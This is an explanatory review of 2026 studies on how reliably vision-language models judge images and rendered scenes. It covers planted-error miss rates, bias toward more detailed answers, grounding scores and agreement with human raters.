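| Type of error | What the judge got wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Finding or recognising part of the scene | 150 | 40% |
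| Attribute | Colour, size, shape or another property | 150 | 40% |
| Spatial | How parts of the scene stand to one another | 76 | 20% |

The paper does not report how many verdicts these 376 errors came from. LEGO descriptions average 9.6 constraints each, so 100 pairs would have about 960, and GPT-4.1 would have misjudged roughly 39% of them. Its constraint-level scores on the full test suggest an error rate nearer 30%, but both figures are estimates.

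The three counts don't show that spatial relations are easier for judges. Each wrong verdict has only one label, and a judge that mistakes a stool for the chair makes an identification error before its grasp of "next to" is tested. About 60% of LEGO's constraints concern the floor plan or the placement of objects, which makes 20% look low for spatial errors, but some of those constraints are really about shape ("the room is square shaped"). We can't turn the counts into error rates without knowing how many constraints called for each kind of reading.

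The tally also leaves out every misreading that happened to end in the right verdict. For example, it omits the judge's report of a flashlight and a laptop in a room with neither, because the judge correctly failed the scene. SceneEval failed the same scene after mistaking a black painting on the wall for the laptop.

### Planting one error at a time

Perturbation tests can measure the share of errors a judge misses, because the researchers know exactly what they changed and how often. The largest test of this kind for VLM judges is FOCUS, the benchmark that Khan and colleagues built to compare judging formats. It covers answers to questions about images, as well as images generated from written prompts, but not rendered 3D rooms.

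Khan and colleagues chose 600 questions with images and 750 image prompts from 14 existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each question, and Gemini 3 Pro Image drew a good picture for each prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote each answer to contain one kind of error. For each picture, it wrote an instruction for adding an error, and the image model edited the original accordingly. Annotators checked the results, threw out errors that were too obvious or made no sense, and set aside edits that didn't make the answer or picture worse.

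That left 4,089 edited outputs of 40 kinds, of which 3,097 were harmful and 992 harmless. Six of the kinds correspond closely to LEGO's three types of error:

| What changed | Example in a text answer | Cases | Example in a generated image | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Strawberries on a table become raspberries | 105 | A human astronaut becomes a white robot | 87 |
| Attribute | Rainbow sprinkles become chocolate ones | 91 | A matte vase becomes glossy | 98 |
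| Position | A cardboard tiger in front of cereal boxes moves behind them | 90 | A knife to the right of a basket moves to the left | 86 |

The definition of a miss depends on the grading format. In single-answer scoring, the judge misses an error if it gives the damaged version the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, where the judge sees the two versions in both orders, it misses the error if it fails to choose the original. In reference-guided grading, where the original is the reference, it misses the error if it gives the damaged version full marks.

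These are the percentages of harmful edits each judge missed. "By aspect" means the prompt asked for separate grades on qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

| Judge | Output | Single, plain | Single, by aspect | Pairwise, plain | Pairwise, by aspect | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text | 32.3 | 27.8 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | 44.1 | 28.2 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
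| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text | 41.6 | 24.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Text | 40.6 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Image | 46.2 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 17.7 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Image | 53.6 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Image | 53.1 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Image | 54.8 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 27.8 |

Every judge missed more errors in images than in text answers, whatever the format. With the plain prompt, three of the four judges gave a damaged picture the same score as the original more than half the time. Judges did much better in pairwise comparison, missing a third of the errors, but guessing between the two pictures would miss only about half. Adding a general scoring rubric to the plain prompt did not help judges score single text answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed more errors with the rubric (47.6%) than without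 it.

Khan and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge by its general reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 often ranked high on general leaderboards, but in plain pairwise comparison of text answers it missed 22.8% of errors, compared with 13.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The published results group the 40 kinds into eight broad categories, so there is no separate miss rate for changes of object, attribute or position. In text answers, these three belong to visual grounding. Under single-answer scoring, visual grounding and semantic interpretation (cultural details, mood, logical consistency) were the hardest categories. In images, judges did worst on errors in physical plausibility, such as a bowling ball that leaves no dent in a trampoline, and best on errors in scene coherence, such as a cartoon bridge in a realistic forest. The image category corresponding to visual grounding fell between these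 two.

### A changed score is not always a detected error

These miss rates look less reassuring because GPT-5.4 changed its score for text answers almost as often after harmless edits as after harmful ones. A good judge should lower its score for a harmful edit and keep it the same for any of the 992 harmless ones. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 changed its score for 55.9% of the harmful edits to text answers and 52.2% of the harmless ones. When it graded by aspect, the figures rose to 71.8% and 71.6%.

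Grading by aspect cut GPT-5.4's miss rate from 44.1% to 28.2%, but the model got no better at telling harmful edits from harmless ones. It changed its scores more often for both. The miss rate fell partly because Khan and colleagues count an error as missed only if every relevant score stays the same, and grading by aspect produces more scores that could change. They also suggest that it makes judges too sensitive to small, harmless differences.

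The same pattern holds for images. Grading by aspect reduced the four judges' average miss rate from 52% to 39%. But with either prompt, harmful edits changed a score 10.5 percentage points more often than harmless edits did.

This comparison may slightly understate how well the judges tell harmful edits from harmless ones, because the published figures count any change of score, up or down. Harmful edits could have lowered the score nearly every time while harmless ones moved it in both directions. Some of the "harmless" edits may also have been borderline. Still, a miss rate doesn't measure how often a judge changes its score for a harmless edit, so a developer who chose a prompt by miss rate alone could end up with a judge that changes its scores more often but is no better at telling which edits are harmful.

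Pairwise comparison has a similar problem. When judges compared images by aspect, only 14% of the harmless edits left the verdict unaffected, against 23% of the harmful ones. Judges picked a winner between two equally good pictures at least as readily as they picked an undamaged picture over a damaged one. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to choose, although their prompts allowed a tie. They do not say which picture won. If it was usually the original, the judges may have been reacting to traces of editing, which would also explain some of pairwise comparison's success with harmful edits.

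The reference-guided results need similar care, because the reference was the original output before Gemini damaged it, so the judge only had to spot the difference. Khan and colleagues therefore reran two judges with freshly generated references. On text answers, the miss rate rose slightly, from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen3.5. On images, it fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5.

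Khan and colleagues take the fall in misses as a sign that judges benefit from a reference that is correct but looks different. The scoring could also explain it. The judge was prompted to grade how closely the picture matched the reference, and an error counted as missed only if the picture got full marks. When the two pictures visibly differ, the judge could deduct marks for those differences without detecting the planted error.

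### More reasoning, and errors that cost nothing

Longer reasoning did not reliably help judges catch more errors when Khan and colleagues reran structured versions of single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Across text and images, more reasoning helped only in single-answer scoring of text. In single-answer scoring of images, the medium setting was best and the high setting did badly. In pairwise comparison, more reasoning generally worsened results for both text and images. The researchers could not see the models' reasoning, so the cause is unknown.

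Another possibility is that judges detect errors without penalizing them. To check, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search their Gemini judge's written justifications for any mention of a mistake. Sometimes the justification described an error but the score did not change. This was more common in single-answer scoring than in pairwise comparison, where the judge's explanation and choice usually agreed.

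But counting these cases as detections improved the results only marginally. Even this small improvement may be overstated, since Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for any mistake, not necessarily the planted one. For this judge at least, most misses were errors it never mentioned, so a better rule for turning comments into scores would recover few of them. Khan and colleagues did not run the same check on the other three judges.

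### What a planted error can tell us

A perturbation test is useful because it isolates one error, so nothing else about the picture can explain the result. If moving the knife from one side of the basket to the other doesn't change the score, the judge either didn't detect the change or gave it no weight.

However, a judge's error rate on ordinary outputs depends on how often errors like the planted ones occur, as well as on how many of them it misses. A judge that misses 46% of such errors would give an undeserved grade to about 9% of all images if one in five contained such an error, and to 23% if half did. Ordinary errors also differ from planted ones. The annotators rejected edits that were too obvious, so FOCUS contains unusually many subtle errors, and a judge would presumably catch more of the obvious errors that a poor image generator makes. But real outputs often contain several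 errors, and a judge that notices one may miss the others.

FOCUS also doesn't measure how well people find these errors unaided. The annotators who approved the edits saw the original beside the altered version, with a description of the change and, for text, the altered words highlighted. Checking a known error this way is far easier than finding an unknown one. Someone grading a single picture of a kitchen might well overlook that the vase is glossy.

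Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the good answers and the errors, and it was also one of the four judges, with the lowest miss rate in most of the comparisons. Self-preference could explain that low rate, since the right choice in every text pair was Gemini's own unaltered answer. But Gemini may also have produced errors that are especially hard for models like itself to detect, because its notes on its edits often explain why a VLM judge would find the error hard to spot. These possible biases make the ranking of the four judges less certain than the finding that all four missed many errors.

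### Two views that can't both be true

A judge of 3D scenes often sees the same room from several angles and must recognize that a chair in one picture is the same chair in another. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash, 2026) tested this with pairs of pictures in which one object breaks the rules of perspective.

The researchers started from Hypersim, a collection of realistic computer-generated interiors with several views of each scene. For each test item, they took three views of a scene, erased one object from the second, filled the hole with plausible background, and pasted in the same object as it appears in the third. The first and second views are then consistent except for one object, such as a chair, which appears at an angle that would be impossible if it hadn't moved. They inspected the results by hand and kept 615 pairs.

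One experiment used GPT-4o as a judge of video. GPT-5 wrote a caption for the first view. GPT-4o then saw two candidate "videos" of two frames each, one with the true second view and one with the altered view, and answered whether each video showed what the caption described. Each video's score was the probability GPT-4o gave to "yes". GPT-4o scored the video with the true second view higher 50.1% of the time, about the same as chance. With 615 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 54%.

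This result is easy to over-interpret, because GPT-4o was not asked about consistency. The caption came from the first view, which is the same in both videos, and a chair at an impossible angle still matches a caption that mentions a chair. A judge that answered the literal question perfectly would therefore have no reason to prefer either video. Earlier work had found that scores of this kind also track how realistic an image looks, but Khangaonkar and colleagues suspected that this sensitivity would not extend to 3D geometry. They reason that a judge that understood the geometry would still prefer the consistent video. The experiment does show that a standard check of whether a video matches its caption does not detect broken geometry. That matters if a developer uses the score as a general measure of quality or as a training signal.

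The direct version of the task is better evidence about the models' ability. The researchers labelled the objects in the first view with up to 26 letters and asked which object was inconsistent between the views. People were right 84.8% of the time. The best model, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.4% and GPT-4o scored 19.0%. Guessing would give 7.9%.

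Even these scores slightly overstate the models' ability. When the researchers left the second view unaltered, there was no right answer, yet GPT-5 still picked the designated object 13.7% of the time, probably because the selection rules favoured the kinds of object that models tend to name. When the researchers cut out an object and pasted it back unchanged, GPT-5 chose it 15.1% of the time, hardly more than with no edit, so the models were not simply spotting the edges of pasted objects.

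More reasoning again didn't help. GPT-5 scored 34.2% at the low reasoning setting, 31.4% at medium and 30.2% at high, though with 615 pairs the decline could be due to chance. A weighted vote of all the models also helped little, reaching 35.0%. The models tended to fail on the same pairs while choosing different wrong answers, and a vote can't recover a correct answer that few models gave.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the object and its distance. GPT-5 at the low setting found 61% of the altered pictures on walls but only 24% of the altered chairs and 15% of the sofas, while people found around 85% of each. It was correct on 45% of distant objects and 27% of near ones, while people did equally well on both. A single average for "spatial reasoning" would hide these differences, and the low figures for chairs and sofas are the most worrying for furnished rooms.

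The models here are older than the four in FOCUS, so the gap with people may have narrowed. Models can also learn the task. Fine-tuning on such pairs raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, from 24.7% to 69.2% on scenes it had not been trained on. On a sample from a larger set, made from real video and with fewer objects to choose from, GPT-5 scored 52.4%, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

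### Right answers from the wrong place

Some spatial checks are easier than this. *SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026) compares VLMs that draw their reasoning on top of an image with the same models answering in text alone. In one test, the models judged whether a proposed path through a maze reached the goal without crossing a wall, a question with a definite right answer. Answering in text, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 99.3% of the time and GPT-5 92.3%. But a maze is a flat drawing, so the models didn't have to deal with hidden objects or reconcile two views.

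GPT-5 did less well at counting, which looks simpler. Collins and colleagues asked the models to count objects and put a numbered marker on each one, then checked whether each marker fell inside an object's outline box. Gemini 3 Pro Preview counted correctly 94.5% of the time, with a marker accuracy of 95.9%. GPT-5 counted correctly 75.4% of the time, but its marker accuracy was only 51.0%.

Some of that gap comes from inaccurate drawing rather than poor perception. When connecting dots, GPT-5 typically placed its marks 40 pixels off target, even with a coordinate grid, while Gemini was off by about 5. But the count alone would not have shown that half the markers were in the wrong place. A judge that checks "three chairs" by counting can correctly pass that constraint without having located the chairs. It then has no reliable way to check a constraint about what stands beside one of them.

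## Does a judge ignore the image, or fail to read it?

A judge that accepts a description that calls a red chair blue may have taken the colour from the text without checking the image, or it may have looked at the chair and misread its colour. These failures need different fixes, since sharper renders won't help a judge that ignores the image, and telling it to look harder won't help if it can't make out the chair. In an intermediate case, the judge reads the colour correctly but gives it too little weight against a confident, well-written answer.

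### Why accuracy on pairs can't settle it

When people compare two answers about an image, the one that describes it correctly is often also fuller and better written. A judge can therefore pick the answer people preferred without seeing the image.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measured how much the image adds. The researchers ran six judges with and without the image on the pairs from Chen and colleagues' benchmark and on 1,247 harder pairs from another benchmark, VL-RewardBench. These are the percentages of pairs on which each judge agreed with people:

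| Judge | Chen and colleagues' pairs, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |

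Supplying the image changed accuracy by between −1 and +4 percentage points. A change this small doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that judges are "nearly blind to images". If the image corrected 16% of a judge's verdicts and made another 14% wrong, it would change 30% of the verdicts but raise accuracy by only 2 points.

### A preference for the more detailed answer

To find out what the judges were relying on, the researchers gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers without the image. They asked which answer was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. Human annotators did the same for 100 pairs from each benchmark, and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from one and 94% from the other.

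Informativeness bias is a judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. On Chen and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they didn't, a bias of 59 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 79.9% and 39.3%. Both judges did worse than chance when people preferred the less informative answer, so extra detail was leading them to the wrong one.

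In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly said that the name wasn't visible. The other gave an invented name and said it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show a name.

People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of these pairs. A rule that always picked that answer, without using the image, would score 68%, about the same as the best of the eight judges in the study's main comparison (Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 67.6%). Accuracy on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the image. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that people preferred the less informative answer half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

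A preference for long answers explains only part of the bias. In one test, GPT-4o padded the shorter answer with repetition to match the length of the longer one. On pairs that ended up within five words of each other, GPT-4o's bias as a judge fell from 59 points to 45, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 41 to 34.

The judges got some information from the image, but often not enough to outweigh a detailed answer. Removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points, and the image helped most on pairs where the extra detail was misleading.

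The measure depends heavily on the human labels. It assumes that people who preferred the less detailed answer did so because the other one was wrong, although some may just like short answers. The labels also contained many errors, which the researchers corrected by hand before testing. In one case, people had preferred an answer that placed an American flag to the right of a red car and then advised pushing the car left to bring the two closer. The paper shows four such errors but doesn't report how many labels changed, so we can't tell how much the corrections affected the results.

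### Making the judge write down what it sees

The study's remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge check both answers against the image before comparing them. The judge corrects the answers, removes claims the image doesn't support, and merges what remains into a single reference. It then compares the original answers with that reference. This roughly doubles the running time.

On Chen and colleagues' pairs, BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and Llama 3.2 Vision's from 65.3% to 75.1%. Across eight judges and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points. A simpler method, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses that answer as the reference, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy slightly. The judge's own answer left out many details, and the judge then marked down candidates for mentioning those details even when they were true.

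BIRCH keeps the model and the image the same, so it gives the judge no new information. Its success is good evidence that these judges could read more of the image than their verdicts reflected. The gains were smaller for models with weaker vision, as expected if a judge can correct only what it can see.

But BIRCH only partly fixes the problem. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o with BIRCH still agreed with them only 45.3% of the time. The reference also sometimes repeats an error from an answer. In one chart, a celebrity's videos had 5,200 million likes, but GPT-4o copied the figure of 5.2 million from the wrong answer into the reference.

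### Asking the judge directly

The park example shows that a judge can know the right answer and still choose the wrong one. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how often this happens. They paired correct responses with altered versions that differed only in a visual detail, such as a colour or a count. When a judge failed to score the correct response higher, they checked whether it could answer the underlying question about the image by itself.

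| Judge | All errors | Also wrong when asked directly | Right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

In slightly more than half of the errors, the judge answered the question correctly but did not prefer the correct response. The judges did better when the altered response also contained bad reasoning, which suggests that they rely partly on flaws in the text.

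The split is approximate because a judge may guess the right answer to the direct question, and the question may not be about the exact detail that changed. Answering one short question is also easier than checking every claim in two long responses. Both judges are small, and the split may differ for larger models. In FOCUS, Gemini 3.1 Pro's justifications never mentioned most of the errors it missed, but we can't tell from that whether it could have found them if asked.

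### Reacting to an image without using it

Another way to test whether a judge relies on the image is to add, remove or replace it and see if the verdict changes. But a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to what the image shows.

In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket" and asked them to label how figuratively each sentence used its phrase. Attaching an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, even though the prompt told the judges to ignore it. An image of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Where the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of what the images showed.

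Meanwhile, average agreement with the human majority was nearly the same with no image (54.4%), a matching image (53.7%) and a misleading one (54.7%). The changes in judgment cancelled out, as they might in a comparison of accuracy with and without an image. The judges should have ignored the image here, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they use images that matter. It does show that a judge can react to an image without using its content. This also happens in recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though less often.

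Testing a judge by blanking the image has the same weakness. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found that four proprietary judges changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank, but only 57% when an unrelated image replaced it. A judge that relied on the image's content should have changed its verdict about as often in both cases. Their main test therefore changes one fact in the image and keeps everything else the same.

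### The Verdict Grounding Score

Khanbayov and Kurban start with a correct piece of step-by-step reasoning about a chart, called a trace, and make a corrupted copy that misdescribes the chart. For example, the copy might call the tallest bar blue when it is red. They keep the wording fluent so that only the image can reveal the error. They then take three measurements.

The researchers edit the chart so that the tallest bar is blue, as the corrupted trace claims, then show the judge the same trace and record whether its verdict changes. A judge that uses the image should now accept the claim it previously rejected.

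They also re-encode the original image, which alters the file but not what it shows, and record whether the verdict changes anyway. The share of items on which it does is the re-encoding rate. Subtracting it gives the Verdict Grounding Score:

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − re-encoding rate

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always judges correctly scores 1. The score measures only whether verdicts depend on the image, so a judge that always gave the opposite of the right verdict would also score 1.

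Finally, the judge scores each trace alongside the original chart. The detection rate is the share of items on which the correct trace gets the higher score.

A judge can get a low grounding score because it ignores the image, or because it looks at the edited chart and doesn't register the new colour. Its verdict stays the same in both cases. The detection rate helps to separate them because it involves no edit.

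### Deriving the share of missed edits

Suppose the judge reads only the colour of the bar from each image, and its verdict depends on whether that colour matches the trace. On the original chart, the judge then prefers the correct trace exactly when it reads the bar as red. The detection rate is therefore the share of original images that the judge reads correctly.

Now take the corrupted trace, which calls the bar blue. On the original chart, the judge's reading doesn't match it. After the edit, the reading matches only if the judge sees that the bar is now blue. The verdict therefore changes exactly when the judge reads the edited image correctly, and the share of changed verdicts is the share of edited images it reads correctly. This share equals the grounding score plus the re-encoding rate, because the score was made by subtracting that rate. The drop in correct readings from the original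 to the edited images is then

missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − re-encoding rate

Gemini 3.5 Flash had a detection rate of 0.87, a grounding score of 0.70 and a re-encoding rate of about 0.03, averaged over four datasets. By this reasoning, it read 87% of the original images correctly and 73% of the edited ones, which leaves 14% as missed edits. The 14% is a net figure, because any edits that made a fact easier to read would offset others that the judge missed.

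The derivation assumes that each trace depends on a single visual fact, that the two traces are equally convincing as text, and that the judge behaves consistently from one image to the next. Khanbayov and Kurban could ensure this consistency for the models they ran themselves, but not for those they accessed through an online service.

The most fragile assumption is that a judge never misreads the original image as showing the false value. This is reasonable when a fact has many possible values, such as the height of a bar, but it fails when a fact has only two, because every misreading then gives the false one. Suppose a judge reads 80% of the original images and 80% of the edited images correctly, with independent errors. Its verdict would change on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the formula would give 12% missed edits even though the judge reads both sets equally well. Two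 of the four datasets, HallusionBench and MathVista, have facts with only two possible values.

### What the audit of nine judges found

Khanbayov and Kurban used 100 items from ChartQA (charts), 104 from HallusionBench (questions designed to provoke visual mistakes), 16 from MathVista (bar charts with yes/no questions) and 22 from ScienceQA (maps of US states). The averages below give each dataset equal weight, so the 16 MathVista items count as much as the 104 from HallusionBench. ChartQA is shown separately because it is the larger of the two datasets whose facts have more than two values.

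| Judge | Detection, average | Grounding, average | Missed, average | Detection, ChartQA | Grounding, ChartQA | Missed, ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
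| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.48 |

The grounding score was lower than the detection rate for all nine judges on both of the larger datasets, so it tends to understate how much judges depend on the image. Khanbayov and Kurban noticed this pattern before they derived the formula, so they also predicted it in writing for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the prediction held on all four datasets.

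The headline estimate, that the median judge missed 31% of edits on the two larger datasets, depends strongly on HallusionBench. In the published results, the median is about 15% on ChartQA alone and 39% on HallusionBench. Some of that difference may be real, but the formula isn't valid on HallusionBench, so 31% is not a safe estimate of how many edits a typical judge misses.

The detection rate can also show that a judge isn't ignoring the image. A judge that sees only text should prefer the correct trace at most half the time if both traces are equally convincing. Detection exceeded one half in 27 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. In six of these, the grounding score was below 0.20. Khanbayov and Kurban call these six certified false alarms, because an auditor would wrongly conclude that the judge ignores the image. With samples this small, only two of the six are clearly above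 one half, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench (0.71) and Llama 3.2 Vision on ScienceQA (1.00). The other four lie between 0.51 and 0.58.

The most striking result is Llama's on ScienceQA, where it gave the correct trace a higher score on all 22 maps but had a grounding score of 0.00. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 when the map changed, but its scores rarely crossed the threshold between "accept" and "reject". The grounding score counts only changes of verdict, so it reflected almost none of this drop, and the formula would wrongly imply that Llama missed every edit.

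Llama's detection rate was perfect, but when Khanbayov and Kurban asked it directly what the maps showed, its accuracy was 0.86 lower. According to the derivation, the two should be equal. They also attribute this gap to the threshold, but neither measurement uses it. Llama may have been able to tell which of two traces fitted a map better without being able to name the highlighted state.

Llama probably didn't succeed by using the text alone. In an earlier version of the test, judges could reject false answers without the map because those answers were almost never among the question's multiple-choice options. Fixing this cut the dataset from 48 items to 22. Afterwards, five judges that saw no image had detection rates between 0.36 and 0.64.

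If judges missed edits because the edits were too small to see, larger ones should have changed more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by varying the size of the edits to bars in ChartQA. For three of four judges, larger edits did not change more verdicts, and for the fourth the trend was almost flat. The difficulty of seeing small edits therefore doesn't fully explain the misses. A judge may also detect an edit but give more weight to the text, and the formula counts both cases as missed.

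The audit provides little evidence about photographs or furnished rooms. Khanbayov and Kurban tried recolouring objects in photographs, but dropped that dataset because human reviewers accepted only 70% of the edits, below the 95% threshold set in advance.

### Replacing the image with facts

Misreading is easier to isolate when the judge has no persuasive answer to prefer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* with simulated agents that collect keys and open doors in simple grid worlds. A judge had to work out the goal from one successful run, then decide whether another run had achieved it.

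Each of 98 test groups contained a successful run and a failed run with the same actions. The failed run differed because the researchers had changed the world, for instance by moving the goal. The judge got credit only if it judged both runs correctly. It received pictures, a text list of observable facts, or both. The facts did not include the goal or the outcome.

| Judge | Pictures | Facts in text | Both |
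|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.9% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2% | 92.9% | 99.0% |

Both judges improved by about 30 points when given the facts in text. Much of their difficulty with pictures was in working out the goal, which each judge did about 40% of the time from pictures and about 90% from facts.

This is strong evidence that getting information out of the image is a major obstacle, even for fairly recent models. It doesn't measure only how well a model reads the image, because a list of facts also leaves out details that don't matter. The size of the gain is also uncertain for GPT-5.4. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences between the nine types of grid world, the range of plausible gains included zero. GPT-5.4 still failed on nearly a quarter of the groups when given the facts, so reading the image was not its only problem.

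### Matching the remedy to the failure

When judges grade written answers, a large share of their errors comes from giving too little weight to what they can see in the image and too much to the text of the answers, though no experiment here shows a capable judge ignoring images altogether. Misreading the image becomes the bigger problem when judges must extract the facts themselves.

Judging furnished rooms is closer to the second situation, because the judge has no competing answers to compare and its only text is the description. The judges in LEGO rejected about 95% of the perfect scenes, whereas a judge that simply trusted the description would have passed every room. Failing to find or recognise objects can explain those rejections, but trusting the text can't. The text may still cause some errors, such as the flashlight and laptop reported in a room with neither.

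A judge that can read the image but underuses it should benefit from having to record what it sees before comparing answers, as in BIRCH, or from training that penalises reliance on the text. A judge that misreads the image needs clearer views or facts taken from the scene. Developers can tell which problem they have by sampling wrong verdicts and asking the judge directly about each disputed detail, as Park and colleagues did. If the judge correctly identifies a chair as red when asked, for example, clearer views of the chair are unlikely to help.

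## Why do many studies report high agreement with human raters?

Researchers who use a VLM judge often compare its ratings with people's on a sample of their own data and publish the agreement as a reason to trust it. Most of these figures look far better than the holistic kappas of about 0.05 in LEGO. Several 2026 studies show how much agreement depends on the judge's task.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to mark answers to questions about images as right or wrong. People checked 350 of its marks and agreed with 98.3% of them. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that operate a Windows computer. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides whether an agent reached checkpoints such as having the right file open.

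*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has judges answer yes/no questions about pictures that image generators composed from several reference images. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether a model's written reasoning about a photograph is faithful to the scene. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra to check single sentences about which of two shapes is in front.

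*REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs can tell if a photograph is good enough to document physical work, such as fitting solar panels. The 82% agreement it reports is for a hand-written program that uses the scene data and the rendered image, not for a VLM judge.

| Study | Task | Judge | What the judge received | Items | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
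|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Marking answers right or wrong | GPT-5-mini | The answer and the correct answer | 350 | 98.3%, kappa 0.966 | – |
| Zhang | Is a sentence about two shapes true? | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, where they agreed | The image and the sentence | 24 | 23 of 24, kappa 0.91 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Did an agent reach a checkpoint? | Qwen3-VL-Plus | A record of the agent's run | 518 | Kappa 0.867 | – |
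| Li and colleagues | Did the agent finish the task? | Qwen3-VL-Plus | A record of the agent's run | 100 | Kappa 0.827 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes/no questions about generated images | Gemini 3 Pro | The image and the question | 5,924 | 85.3%, kappa 0.642 | Alpha 0.88 |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same | GPT-5.4 | The same | 5,924 | 85.4%, kappa 0.618 | Alpha 0.88 |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same | Doubao 1.8 | The same | 5,924 | 84.9%, kappa 0.617 | Alpha 0.88 |
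| Zheng and colleagues | The same | Qwen3-VL-32B | The same | 5,924 | 80.0%, kappa 0.472 | Alpha 0.88 |
| Sousa and colleagues | Is written reasoning faithful to the scene? | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The reasoning, the true answer and a scene graph, but no image | 198 | Rank correlation 0.49 | Rank correlation 0.44 |
| Perrault and colleagues | Is a photo adequate proof of work? | A program, not a VLM | Scene data and the rendered image | 95 | 82% | 76–92% for most raters |

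### Marking answers against a key

GPT-5-mini has the highest kappa in the table, and its task, comparing a model's answer with a known correct answer, needed the least vision. The models had to answer in at most 64 tokens, and some of the questions were multiple-choice. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that simple text matching could in principle have marked those.

If the answer key lists the chair as red and the model answered "blue", the judge can mark the answer wrong without finding the chair, because whoever wrote the key has already found it. The kappa of 0.966 is therefore good evidence that GPT-5-mini can mark answers against a key, but it gives almost no evidence about whether it could have answered the questions from the images.

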